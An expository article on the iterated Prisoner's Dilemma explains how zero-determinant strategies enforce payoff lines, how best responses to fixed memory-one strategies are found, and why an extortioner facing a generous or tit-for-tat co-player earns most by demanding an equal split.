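# Best responses to fixed unbending strategies in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and when a zero-determinant player prefers a fair split

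## What is a zero-determinant player, and why was it expected to win?

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of cooperation between two self-interested parties who meet repeatedly. A player who uses a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy in this game can enforce a linear relation of its choosing between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson (2012), *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, introduced these strategies. Some of the relations are lopsided: the ZD player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff might, for example, be three times its co-player's. Press and Dyson concluded that a co-player who cares only about its own payoff does best to accept such a demand. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, found fixed strategies against which a lopsided demand lowers the ZD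 player's own payoff, so its best demand is an equal split.

### The game

In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players X and Y choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below lists X's payoff first, with the conventional values in brackets.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| X defects | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

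Two conditions make this a dilemma. The first, T > R > P > S, means each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so two payoff-maximizers get P each when they could have had R. The second, 2R > T + S, means the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c to give the other player a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

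The payoffs measure how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered, as Akin (2013) stresses in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A player who feels guilty after exploiting someone, or fears the victim's friends, has a lower T than the prison sentence alone would suggest, and so may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Repeating the game lets a player respond to defection in later rounds. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which submitted computer programs played one another over many rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won two in a row. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Many readers took its wins as evidence that fair play succeeds, which is part of why the 2012 result drew attention.

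### Strategies that remember one round

Tit-for-tat looks back a single round, and so does every strategy that matters in this section. A memory-one strategy for X consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p = (p1, p2, p3, p4), one for each possible outcome of the previous round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD with X's own move first. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0);
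- win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), which keeps its last move after earning R or T and changes it after S or P;
- always cooperate, (1, 1, 1, 1);
- always defect, (0, 0, 0, 0).

Y's strategy q = (q1, q2, q3, q4) is defined the same way from Y's side. The outcome X sees as CD is DC for Y, so after it X cooperates with probability p2 and Y with probability q3. The next outcome is CC with probability p2q3, CD with probability p2(1 − q3), and so on. The probabilities for each outcome depend only on the outcome before it, so the game is a Markov chain with four states.

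Over a long game the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD settle to some values v1, v2, v3 and v4. The long-run average payoffs follow directly:

s_X = R·v1 + S·v2 + T·v3 + P·v4

s_Y = R·v1 + T·v2 + S·v3 + P·v4

Payoffs are averaged over rounds because play may never settle on one outcome. If two tit-for-tat players start with one cooperating and the other defecting, they swap roles forever and average 2.5 each at conventional payoffs. If both start by cooperating, they earn 3 per round forever, and if both start by defecting, they earn 1. First moves can therefore affect long-run averages, but not when all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

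Press and Dyson proved that a player Y gains no advantage over a memory-one player X by having a longer memory. X's next move depends only on the last outcome, so Y's use of older history affects X only as a kind of extra randomness. Averaging Y's behavior over all the histories that end in the same last outcome gives a memory-one strategy that leaves both players' payoffs unchanged. The controlling player doesn't gain from a long memory either. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) considered games where future rounds count for less than present ones. They found that a player can enforce any payoff relation that a strategy of any complexity could enforce, using only the co-player's last move and the probabilities the player itself had just used.

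### How one player forces a line

The quickest derivation ignores Y, counts how often X switches between cooperating and defecting, and needs only addition. Akin took it from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

Write v1(n) to v4(n) for the probabilities of the four outcomes in round n. X cooperates in round n with probability v1(n) + v2(n), since those are the two outcomes in which X's move is C. X cooperates in round n + 1 with probability p1·v1(n) + p2·v2(n) + p3·v3(n) + p4·v4(n), by the definition of a memory-one strategy. Subtract the first from the second, and the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next is

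(p1 − 1)·v1(n) + (p2 − 1)·v2(n) + p3·v3(n) + p4·v4(n).

Now add these changes up over N rounds. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves X's probability of cooperating at the end minus its probability at the start. That difference can never exceed 1 in size, however long the game. Divide by N, let N grow, and it vanishes:

(p1 − 1)·v1 + (p2 − 1)·v2 + p3·v3 + p4·v4 = 0.

In words, X switches from cooperation to defection as often, in the long run, as it switches back. The proof doesn't use Y's strategy, although that strategy does affect the v's. For example, tit-for-tat has coefficients 0, −1, 1, 0, so v2 = v3, which means X is exploited exactly as often as it exploits Y. The payoff gap s_X − s_Y equals (T − S)(v3 − v2), so the two players earn the same.

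The ZD idea is to choose the four coefficients on purpose. Suppose X picks its probabilities so that, after each outcome, the coefficient equals

φ × [(X's payoff − O) − χ × (Y's payoff − O)],

where the payoffs are those of the outcome itself and φ, O and χ are constants. The equation then turns into a statement about average payoffs, φ drops out, and what remains is

s_X − O = χ(s_Y − O).

Press and Dyson derived this line differently. They showed that any weighted sum of v1 to v4 is proportional to the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix. One column holds the weights, and another holds p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3 and p4, which X alone controls. Here the weights are a combination of the two players' payoffs. When X makes the column it controls proportional to the weights, the determinant is zero, so the same combination of the players' average payoffs is also zero. This is why such strategies are called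 "zero-determinant".

Until recently, the averaging proof assumed that average payoffs converge, but some strategies for Y prevent this. For example, if X plays tit-for-tat while Y alternates between stretches of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last, the running averages never settle. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, removed the assumption by showing that the expected deviation from the line, summed over all rounds so far, stays below a constant that does not grow with the length of the game. The average deviation per round therefore shrinks to zero even when the average payoffs never converge.

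### Three numbers and three kinds of player

Solving for the probabilities gives the general ZD strategy, here in the notation of Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*:

- after CC, p1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − O);
- after CD, p2 = 1 − φ[χ(T − O) + O − S];
- after DC, p3 = φ[T − O + χ(O − S)];
- after DD, p4 = φ(χ − 1)(O − P).

The baseline payoff O lies between P and R, and if Y averages O, so does X. The extortion factor χ is X's surplus over that baseline divided by Y's. The normalization factor φ scales all four probabilities towards or away from (1, 1, 0, 0) without changing the line. It must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1, and the limit depends on the game's payoffs. At χ = 1 the baseline cancels and the line is s_X = s_Y. With the conventional payoffs, tit-for-tat has χ = 1 and φ = 1/5.

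An extortioner sets O = P and χ > 1. Its p4 is then zero, so it never cooperates after mutual defection, and its surplus over P is χ times Y's.

A generous ZD player sets O = R, again with a factor above 1. Its p1 is 1, so it always cooperates after mutual cooperation. On this line neither player can average more than R, and any shortfall from R is larger for the generous player. With conventional payoffs, χ = 2 and φ = 1/8, the formulas give (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), a strategy similar to tit-for-tat but more forgiving. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) compares the two kinds of player. Against an extortioner, Y either earns less than X or both get P, while against a generous player, Y either earns more than X or both get R.

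The equalizer is the limiting case in which χ grows without bound while φ shrinks proportionally. The line becomes flat, and Y's average payoff is O whatever Y does. For example, at conventional payoffs the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives O = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two rounds out of three and Y averages 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in one round out of four, and Y gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, which also averages 2. X cannot fix its own payoff this way. Press and Dyson found only the degenerate strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own first move forever.

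Martin Nowak, Maarten Boerlijst and Karl Sigmund had described equalizers in 1997. Press rediscovered them by accident, as he recounted in Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge. He was searching by computer for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, and his program kept crashing. The crashes all lay on one plane in the space of strategies. They happened because he had assumed that a player's strategy must affect its own score, which he had thought too obvious to check. He took the puzzle to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

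### An extortioner in detail

Let X demand three times Y's surplus at conventional payoffs, so O = 1 and χ = 3. The formulas become p1 = 1 − 4φ, p2 = 1 − 13φ, p3 = 7φ and p4 = 0. Since p2 cannot fall below zero, φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson took the midpoint of the range, φ = 1/26, which gives

p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

X cooperates about 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, half the time after Y has exploited it, 27% of the time after it has exploited Y, and never after mutual defection.

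If Y always cooperates, the only outcomes are CC and DC. X leaves CC with probability 4/26 and leaves DC with probability 7/26, so the game spends 7/11 of its rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. Y therefore averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, about 1.91, and X averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 41/11, about 3.73. X's surplus over 1 is 30/11 and Y's is 10/11, the intended ratio of three to one. A different φ would change both exit probabilities in the same proportion and leave these payoffs unchanged.

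Other co-players land elsewhere on the same line:

| Y's strategy | X earns | Y earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperate or defect by coin toss | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The tit-for-tat row can be derived without simulation. Tit-for-tat forces equal payoffs and X forces a three-to-one split of the surplus, so both conditions hold only when the surplus is zero. Ueda's bound limits the total expected departure from the three-to-one line to 1/φ, here 26 points, over a game of any length. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages at most 0.0026 points a round.

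### Why yielding pays

X's strategy is fixed, and Y wants the largest payoff in the right-hand column of the table. The line slopes upward, so whenever Y gains, X gains three times as much, and Y cannot hurt X without hurting itself. Their interests are therefore aligned, but showing that full cooperation reaches the top of the line takes one more step.

The outcomes CC and DC each contribute 15 to the quantity 3s_X + 2s_Y, while CD contributes 10 and DD contributes 5. Its long-run average therefore cannot exceed 15, and it reaches 15 only if Y defects in a vanishing share of rounds. On X's line s_X = 3s_Y − 2, so the quantity equals 11s_Y − 6, and s_Y can be at most 21/11. Always cooperating earns exactly that, so no strategy can do better, whatever its memory length. The same proof works for other payoffs and other values of χ, with R − S and T − R as the weights. It needs the condition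 2R > T + S to show that CD contributes less than CC. Hilbe and colleagues state the general result that always cooperating is a best response to any extortioner.

Y gains two points by defecting instead of cooperating when X cooperates. But X's probability of cooperating in the next round is then 50% rather than 85%, and if both players end up defecting, X will not be the first to cooperate again. To restore cooperation, Y has to cooperate while X defects, score 0 for that round, and hope that X cooperates in the next.

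When this Y cooperates fully, X's average payoff is (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ). It rises with χ, from 3 at χ = 1 to 3.73 at χ = 3 and 3.94 at χ = 5, and approaches 13/3. Y's average falls from 3 towards 1, the mutual-defection payoff. At 1, Y would have no reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson considered an opponent, Y, that they called an evolutionary player. It adjusts its own four probabilities to raise its own payoff, without considering X's intentions. They simulated one against an extortioner with χ = 5. In ten runs, which differed in how readily each probability could move, Y's small adjustments always led to the same payoffs, 1.59 for Y and 3.94 for X. They had no proof that this always happens, but they found no exception in a much larger set of runs. They advised X to set the strategy and leave it alone, except against a Y that sees X as a fellow strategist and refuses in the hope of better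 terms. The contest then resembles the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it at a cost to both. If X never changes strategy, refusing just leaves Y with a lower payoff.

Winning matches does not guarantee a high total score, so the science writer William Poundstone overstated the result when he summarized it, in the Edge exchange, as cleverness and unfairness triumphing after all. In Shulman (2012), *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Mike Shulman pointed out that tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent but wins tournaments by collecting good scores in many cooperative games. Stewart and Plotkin's tournament included an extortioner with χ = 2, which came second in matches won and second from last in total points. Sigmund and Nowak added, also on Edge, that evolution happens in populations, where a successful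 extortioner soon meets other extortioners. If X's surplus is χ times Y's and Y's is κ times X's, each surplus must equal χκ times itself, so both are zero when χ and κ exceed 1.

These are good objections to extortion as a strategy among many players. They don't change the head-to-head result, where the best reply for a player adapting to a fixed extortioner is to give in.

That result depends on X committing to a strategy while Y adjusts. The rules of the game don't assign the roles that way, though as Chen and Fu observe, earlier work almost always did. Suppose instead that Y keeps a fixed strategy and X, still an extortioner, picks whichever χ earns it the most. If Y always cooperates, X should demand as much as it can. What should X demand if Y's fixed strategy is something else?

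## How is the best response to a fixed strategy found?

To judge how well an extortioner does against a fixed co-player Y, one needs to know the most that any player X could earn against Y. This maximum is easy to compute when Y's four probabilities q never change and X knows them, because X then faces a one-player decision problem.

### A game for one player

Y's chance of cooperating in the next round, y, depends only on the last outcome. With X's move written first, y is q1 after CC, q3 after CD, q2 after DC and q4 after DD. At the conventional payoffs, X expects 3y in the next round if it cooperates and 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y if it defects, so defecting always earns 1 + y more in that round.

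X's choice also affects what follows. If X cooperates, the next outcome is CC with probability y and CD otherwise. If X defects, it is DC with probability y and DD otherwise. Each outcome sets a new y. This is a Markov decision process, a problem with a set of states, a choice to make in each, and a payoff and odds for the next state that depend only on the current state and choice. Here the states are the four outcomes, and X has two choices in each. Cooperating earns X 1 + y fewer points in the current round than defecting, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to states in which Y is more likely to cooperate.

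A co-player who cooperates with the same probability after every outcome therefore gives X no reason to cooperate. Wang and Lin (2019) proved more broadly, in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, that always defecting is the best reply whenever q3 ≤ q1 ≤ q4 ≤ q2. Under this condition, Y is most likely to cooperate after X has exploited it and least likely after the outcomes it likes best.

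### Why one round of memory is enough

X can use the whole history of the game, but some memory-one strategy always does equally well. This follows from Press and Dyson's shortest-memory result, with X as the player who might remember more.

For example, suppose Y plays tit-for-tat and X repeats the cycle defect, defect, cooperate. X has to look back two rounds to know where it is in the cycle. It earns 5, then 1, then 0, an average of 2 per round. X always defects after cooperating, and cooperates half the time after defecting. The memory-one strategy (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) cooperates with these same frequencies and also earns an average of 2.

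McAvoy and Nowak (2019) point out in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* that averaging over histories does not quite give a memory-one strategy, because the averages may still change from round to round. Press and Dyson remove this dependence on the round by averaging again, over all the rounds that followed a given outcome. This gives four fixed numbers, which define a memory-one strategy with the same long-run shares of CC, CD, DC and DD. X therefore can't gain by switching strategies mid-game either.

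More generally, against a co-player who remembers n rounds, at least one best response also remembers n rounds and never randomizes. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, credit this result to *Should I Remember More Than You?* by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, proved the same for games in which future rounds count for less than present ones.

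### Why randomizing adds nothing

X's options are now down to four probabilities, which still leaves infinitely many strategies. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, wrote X's payoff against a fixed q as a ratio of two quadratic forms:

s_X = (½ pQpᵀ + c·p + a) / (½ pQ̄pᵀ + c̄·p + ā).

The matrices Q and Q̄, the vectors c and c̄ and the numbers a and ā depend on Y's probabilities, and Q, c and a also depend on the payoffs. Every diagonal entry of Q and Q̄ is zero, so the formula contains products such as p1p2 but no squares such as p1². If three of X's probabilities are fixed and the fourth is x, the payoff has the form (A + Bx)/(C + Dx). Its slope has the same sign as BC − AD for every x, so as x goes from 0 to 1 the payoff rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. X can therefore move x to 0 or 1 without lowering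 its payoff, then do the same with the other three probabilities in turn. The resulting strategy is deterministic, meaning it never randomizes, and earns at least as much as the original.

This argument requires a denominator that is never zero. Wang and Lin proved that the denominator is nonzero when Y's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, unless X plays (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's first move forever.

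### Sixteen candidates

A deterministic reply sets each of X's four probabilities of cooperating to 0 or 1, so there are 16 such replies. To find the best response, X computes the average payoff of each and chooses the reply with the highest.

Suppose Y plays (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), an example from Wang and Lin, and X tries tit-for-tat. After CC, X cooperates, and the next outcome is CC with probability 0.9 and CD with probability 0.1. After CD, X defects, and the next outcome is DC with probability 0.2 and DD with probability 0.8. After DC, X cooperates, and CC and CD are equally likely. After DD, X defects, and the next outcome is DC with probability 0.1 and DD with probability 0.9. In the long run, CC, CD, DC and DD make up 5/15, 1/15, 1/15 and 8/15 of the outcomes, the shares that these probabilities leave unchanged. X therefore earns an average of (5 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 5 + 8 × 1)/15, or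 1.87, per round.

Always defecting earns X (P(1 − q2) + T·q4)/(1 − q2 + q4), which is 1.67 here. Always cooperating earns (R·q3 + S(1 − q1))/(1 − q1 + q3), which is exactly 2 here. Win-stay lose-shift earns 1.76, and the worst reply, (0, 1, 0, 1), earns 1.57. Always cooperating is the only reply that reaches 2, so it is X's best response.

When Y's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, only 11 of the 16 calculations are necessary. Both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) eventually defect forever, so in the long run they match always defecting. Similarly, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) end up always cooperating. The repeating strategy (1, 1, 0, 0) matches always cooperating or always defecting, depending on its first move.

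McAvoy and Nowak showed this geometrically by plotting the two players' payoffs for every possible reply to a fixed strategy. The points fill a polygon, and each corner comes from one of those 11 deterministic replies. In their example, six of the 11 are corners and the other five fall inside. X's best response is the corner with the highest payoff for X. If the fixed player uses a ZD strategy, the polygon collapses into the line that the strategy enforces.

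Checking the whole list is safer than improving a strategy by small steps, because small steps can stop at a corner that is better than everything near it but isn't the best corner. Wang and Lin argued that small improvements must reach the best response because the payoff is monotone in each probability, but monotonicity doesn't rule out such corners. For example, if Y plays (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), cooperating reliably only after mutual cooperation, then always defecting earns X 1.04. No small change in X's probabilities raises that payoff, yet always cooperating earns 1.5.

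### Best responses to familiar strategies

The table applies the method at conventional payoffs. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift open by cooperating.

| Y's fixed strategy | X's best response | X earns | Y earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperate or defect by coin toss | Always defect | 3 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
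| Win-stay lose-shift | Always cooperate, or always defect | 3 | 3, or 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | Alternate | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | Always cooperate | 2 | 3.67 |
| Extortioner with χ = 3 | Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The tit-for-tat row is a simple example. Tit-for-tat copies X's last move, so X only has to track that move. X can cooperate forever and earn 3 per round, defect forever and earn 1, or alternate and average 2.5.

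Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if the two players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If Y plays this strategy and both players are cooperating, X can keep cooperating and earn 3 per round. If X always defects instead, it earns 5 while Y cooperates, then 1 in the next round, when Y defects. The moves now match, so Y returns to cooperation and the cycle repeats. X's average is (T + P)/2, which is also 3 because 2R = T + P at the conventional payoffs. With other payoffs, cooperation is the better reply if 2R is larger than T + P, and defection is better if it is smaller. The same comparison matters when an extortioner meets win-stay lose-shift. At the conventional payoffs, X earns the same from either reply, but Y averages 3 if X cooperates and 0.5 if X defects.

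In the sixth row, Y cooperates half the time after X has cooperated and a tenth of the time after X has defected. Always cooperating earns X 1.5 and always defecting earns it 1.4. Alternating earns more than either, because X defects in the rounds when Y is most likely to cooperate and cooperates in the rounds when Y will probably defect.

Strategies like this one and tit-for-tat depend only on the other player's moves. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues showed in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) that X can respond optimally to such a strategy by considering only X's own moves, over as many rounds as Y remembers. This matters for longer memories, because there are 65,536 deterministic replies to check against a general co-player who remembers two rounds, but only 16 if that co-player ignores its own moves.

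The search is even shorter in the donation game. A cooperator loses c and gives the other player b, whatever the other player does, so X's payoff depends only on how often each player cooperates. If Y cooperates with probability u after X cooperates and w after X defects, always cooperating earns X bu − c and always defecting earns bw. Every other reply earns a weighted average of the two, so always cooperating is a best response exactly when b(u − w) is at least c. Lesigang and colleagues use the general form of this result, which holds for every game in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff. The conventional game isn't one of them, because T + S = 5 while R + P = 4, so alternating between cooperation and defection can be the best response.

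### When the first move matters

If Y's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, X can steer play from any outcome to any other, so the opening round has no effect on the best long-run payoff. If some of them are 0 or 1, the opening round can have a large effect.

Suppose Y plays win-stay lose-shift and opens with a defection, while X always cooperates. Y earns 5 and repeats its move, so X earns 0 in every round. X can escape by defecting once. Y then switches to cooperation because both players defected, and if X returns to cooperating, both cooperate from then on. If X also plays win-stay lose-shift, it makes this correction and averages 3 per round in the long run from any start. Always defecting also averages 3 from any start.

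Some openings permanently limit X's payoff. Suppose Y plays (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. If Y opens with cooperation, X can earn 3 per round forever by cooperating from the first round. Once either player defects, Y never cooperates again, and X can earn at most 1 per round from then on. Against co-players like this, X has to compute each reply's payoff separately for each opening.

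### Several co-players at once

So far X has faced one co-player whose probabilities it knows. If X must use the same strategy against several co-players, its payoff is a sum of ratios, which can peak at probabilities between 0 and 1. In an example from Wang and Lin, nine of ten co-players play (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), and the best reply to them is always to cooperate, which earns 2. The tenth plays (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6), and the best reply to it is always to defect, which earns 4. Against the whole group, the best deterministic memory-one strategy is tit-for-tat, which averages 1.90, while the randomizing strategy (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) averages 2.02.

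Longer memory now helps as well. A player who could recognize its co-player from the early rounds would cooperate with the nine, defect against the tenth and average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. Zhu and Lin showed that when X meets a co-player drawn from a known list of types, the best response is hard to compute and may need more than any fixed length of memory, because each move gives X more evidence of the co-player's type. This is consistent with Press and Dyson's result, which is about one co-player with one strategy.

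Glynatsi and Knight tested both points numerically, using conventional payoffs. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew two random memory-one opponents and searched for the single memory-one strategy with the highest average payoff against the pair. They used Bayesian optimization, which is designed for problems with several local peaks. To check whether the strategies they found were extortionate, they took each one's coefficients (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4), found the nearest coefficients that give a ZD line with baseline P, and summed the squared differences. A sum of zero means the strategy gives exactly such a line.

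The median score was 0.17 and the mean 0.34. One winner in twenty scored above 1.05, and the highest score was 2.47. Glynatsi and Knight concluded that the best responses were often not extortionate, and the high scores support this. The low scores are harder to interpret. Tit-for-tat scores exactly 0 because it enforces equal payoffs, and always defecting scores only 0.06, so a winner with a low score may be fair or uncooperative rather than extortionate. Glynatsi and Knight did not report how many winners were extortionate.

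The memory test used a strategy called Gambler, which bases each move on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last move and its own last move. This gives 17 probabilities to choose, including the one for the opening move. Gambler was optimized against 152 random pairs of opponents by simulating games of 500 rounds, 200 times each. It never did worse than the best memory-one strategy and often did better. Its only extra information is the opponent's first two moves, which would be useless against a single known opponent but help show which member of a pair it is facing.

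### The best response and the best extortion

When X replies optimally, Y's payoff depends on how much more often Y cooperates after X cooperates than after X defects, and on what X has to give up to get that cooperation. A fixed strategy alone does not guarantee Y a fair split. Every co-player in the table of familiar strategies is fixed, yet Y's payoff against an optimal X ranges from 0 for always cooperate to 3.73 for the extortioner, which leaves X with 1.91. X can do no better than equal payoffs against tit-for-tat, but does best against a coin-tosser by always defecting.

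That table lists unrestricted best responses, where X may use any strategy. If X must be an extortioner, its restricted best response is the factor χ that earns it the most. The restricted and unrestricted best responses can be very different.

| Y's fixed strategy | Most an extortioner can earn | Most any strategy can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Approaches 4.33 as χ grows | 5 |
| Cooperate or defect by coin toss | Approaches 2.79 as χ grows | 3 |
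| Tit-for-tat | 1, for every χ above 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1, for every χ above 1 | 1 |

Against the coin-tosser, an extortioner cooperates in (χ + 4)/(7χ + 3) of all rounds, and each time it earns 1.5 points less on average than it would by defecting. As χ grows, this share falls towards 1/7, so the extortioner always scores less than a player who defects every round.

Against any fixed memory-one co-player, some deterministic reply earns at least as much as any reply that randomizes. An extortioner always randomizes, so it can tie for the best payoff but never beat every deterministic reply. After mutual cooperation, it cooperates with probability 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P), which is below 1 because χ exceeds 1 and above 0 because of the upper limit on φ.

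Chen and Fu's result that an extortioner does best by demanding an equal split applies only to the restricted choice. Even if a fixed strategy pushes an extortioner's best χ down towards 1, another kind of player might still have a better option, such as always defecting. Ruling that out requires checking the full list of replies, which also shows whether Y is a partner strategy, meaning that no co-player can earn more than R against it.

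## Why can a larger demand leave the extortioner with less?

An extortioner controls the ratio between the two players' surpluses over P, but not their size. Raising χ from 1 to 3 increases the extortioner's share of the total surplus from a half to three quarters, so the extortioner gains only if the total shrinks by less than a third. How much the total shrinks depends on Y's fixed strategy. Against a generous ZD player, it always shrinks too much for the extortioner to gain, and two straight lines show why.

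### Where the two lines cross

Let X be an extortioner with factor χ, and let Y be a generous ZD player with baseline R and factor κ > 1. Each player enforces its own line:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

s_Y − R = κ(s_X − R)

Both equations must hold, so the payoffs lie where the lines cross. The second equation gives s_Y − P = (R − P) + κ(s_X − R). Putting that into the first and collecting the terms in s_X gives

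s_X = [P(χ − 1) + Rχ(κ − 1)] / (χκ − 1).

The two weights in the numerator, χ − 1 on P and χ(κ − 1) on R, add up to the denominator. X's payoff is therefore a weighted average of the two baselines, its own and Y's. At χ = 1 all the weight is on R. As χ rises, the weight on P grows relative to the weight on R, and X's payoff falls. The derivative confirms it:

ds_X/dχ = −(R − P)(κ − 1) / (χκ − 1)²,

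which is negative whenever R > P and κ > 1.

On a graph with X's payoff on the horizontal axis, X's line passes through (P, P) with slope 1/χ, and Y's line passes through (R, R) with slope κ. Raising χ flattens X's line but leaves Y's unchanged, so the point where they cross moves down Y's line, away from (R, R), and both players' payoffs fall. Chen and Fu use this graph to explain how extortion can "backfire".

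With conventional payoffs and κ = 2, the numbers are:

| χ | X earns | Y earns | Total surplus over P | X's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 75% |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 91% |
| No limit | tends to 2 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | tends to 100% |

X's share of the surplus can at most double, from half to all of it, but the surplus here falls to a quarter of its starting value. X's lead over Y still grows, from 0 at χ = 1 to 0.67 at χ = 2 and 0.80 at χ = 3. X would therefore demand as much as possible if it cared only about beating Y, but would demand an equal split to maximize its own score.

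The normalization factor φ appears in neither line, so it doesn't affect these payoffs. First moves don't affect them either, because Akin proved that the long-run payoffs of two ZD players depend only on the two lines, except for one pair of strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, solved the same two equations for any pair of baselines. If the baselines are equal, both players earn that baseline whatever their factors, so two generous players both get R and two extortioners both get P.

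The argument also works if Y's baseline is some O between P and R. O then replaces R in the formula, and an equal split gives each player O. More generally, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) classifies every ZD strategy with a baseline above P as unbending, along with some strategies that are not ZD.

### What happens in the rounds

The lines show that X must lose, but not in which rounds. One example uses the generous strategy with κ = 2 from earlier, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), and two extortioners with φ in the middle of its range. The extortioner with χ = 2 plays (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), and the one with χ = 3 plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

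When X raises χ from 2 to 3, the share of rounds in which it exploits Y rises from 19% to 21%, but mutual cooperation falls from 32% to 21% and mutual defection rises from 44% to 54%. Per round, X gains about 0.10 points from the extra exploitation and another 0.10 from the extra mutual defection, but loses 0.34 from the reduced cooperation.

The extra defection comes from Y's response to exploitation. After X defects against it, Y cooperates with probability only 1/8 in the next round, so both players often end up defecting. After mutual defection, X never cooperates and Y does so with probability 1/4, so both earn 1 per round until Y cooperates. A more demanding extortioner defects more often after mutual cooperation and is less likely to return to it, so it spends more of the game in mutual defection. Changing φ changes the share of rounds spent in each outcome, but for χ = 3 the average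 payoffs stay at 2.2 for X and 1.4 for Y.

### How generous should the generous player be?

Y's factor κ determines how much X loses by demanding more. At χ = 1, the slope of X's payoff is −(R − P)/(κ − 1), so even a small demand lowers X's payoff sharply when κ is close to 1 but hardly at all when κ is large. In the limit of large κ, Y becomes an equalizer that gives X a payoff of R whatever X does, and X no longer has a reason to be fair.

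Punishing costs Y points too. If X stays at χ = 3, the payoffs are:

| Y's factor κ | X earns | Y earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 1.57 |

Y would get 1.91 by always cooperating. So a Y that gives X a strong incentive to be fair also does worst if X ignores the incentive.

Akin had recommended this kind of reply to extortion in 2013. He observed that in a long game, each player sees enough moves to estimate the other's strategy. Y can then use a generous strategy to make X a credible offer. X can switch to a strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and earn R, or "be locked below R".

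### Tit-for-tat: a drop instead of a slide

As κ falls to 1, the generous player becomes tit-for-tat, which enforces s_X = s_Y. The formula then gives R no weight, so every extortioner earns P, as the one with χ = 3 did earlier.

At χ = 1 the two lines coincide, so they have no single crossing point and the payoffs depend on the opening moves. If both players open by cooperating, they continue to cooperate and earn R. X's payoff therefore drops from 3 to 1 as soon as χ exceeds 1. The drop is almost as abrupt against generous players with κ just above 1. With κ = 1.01, raising χ from 1 to 1.1 cuts X's payoff from 3 to 1.20.

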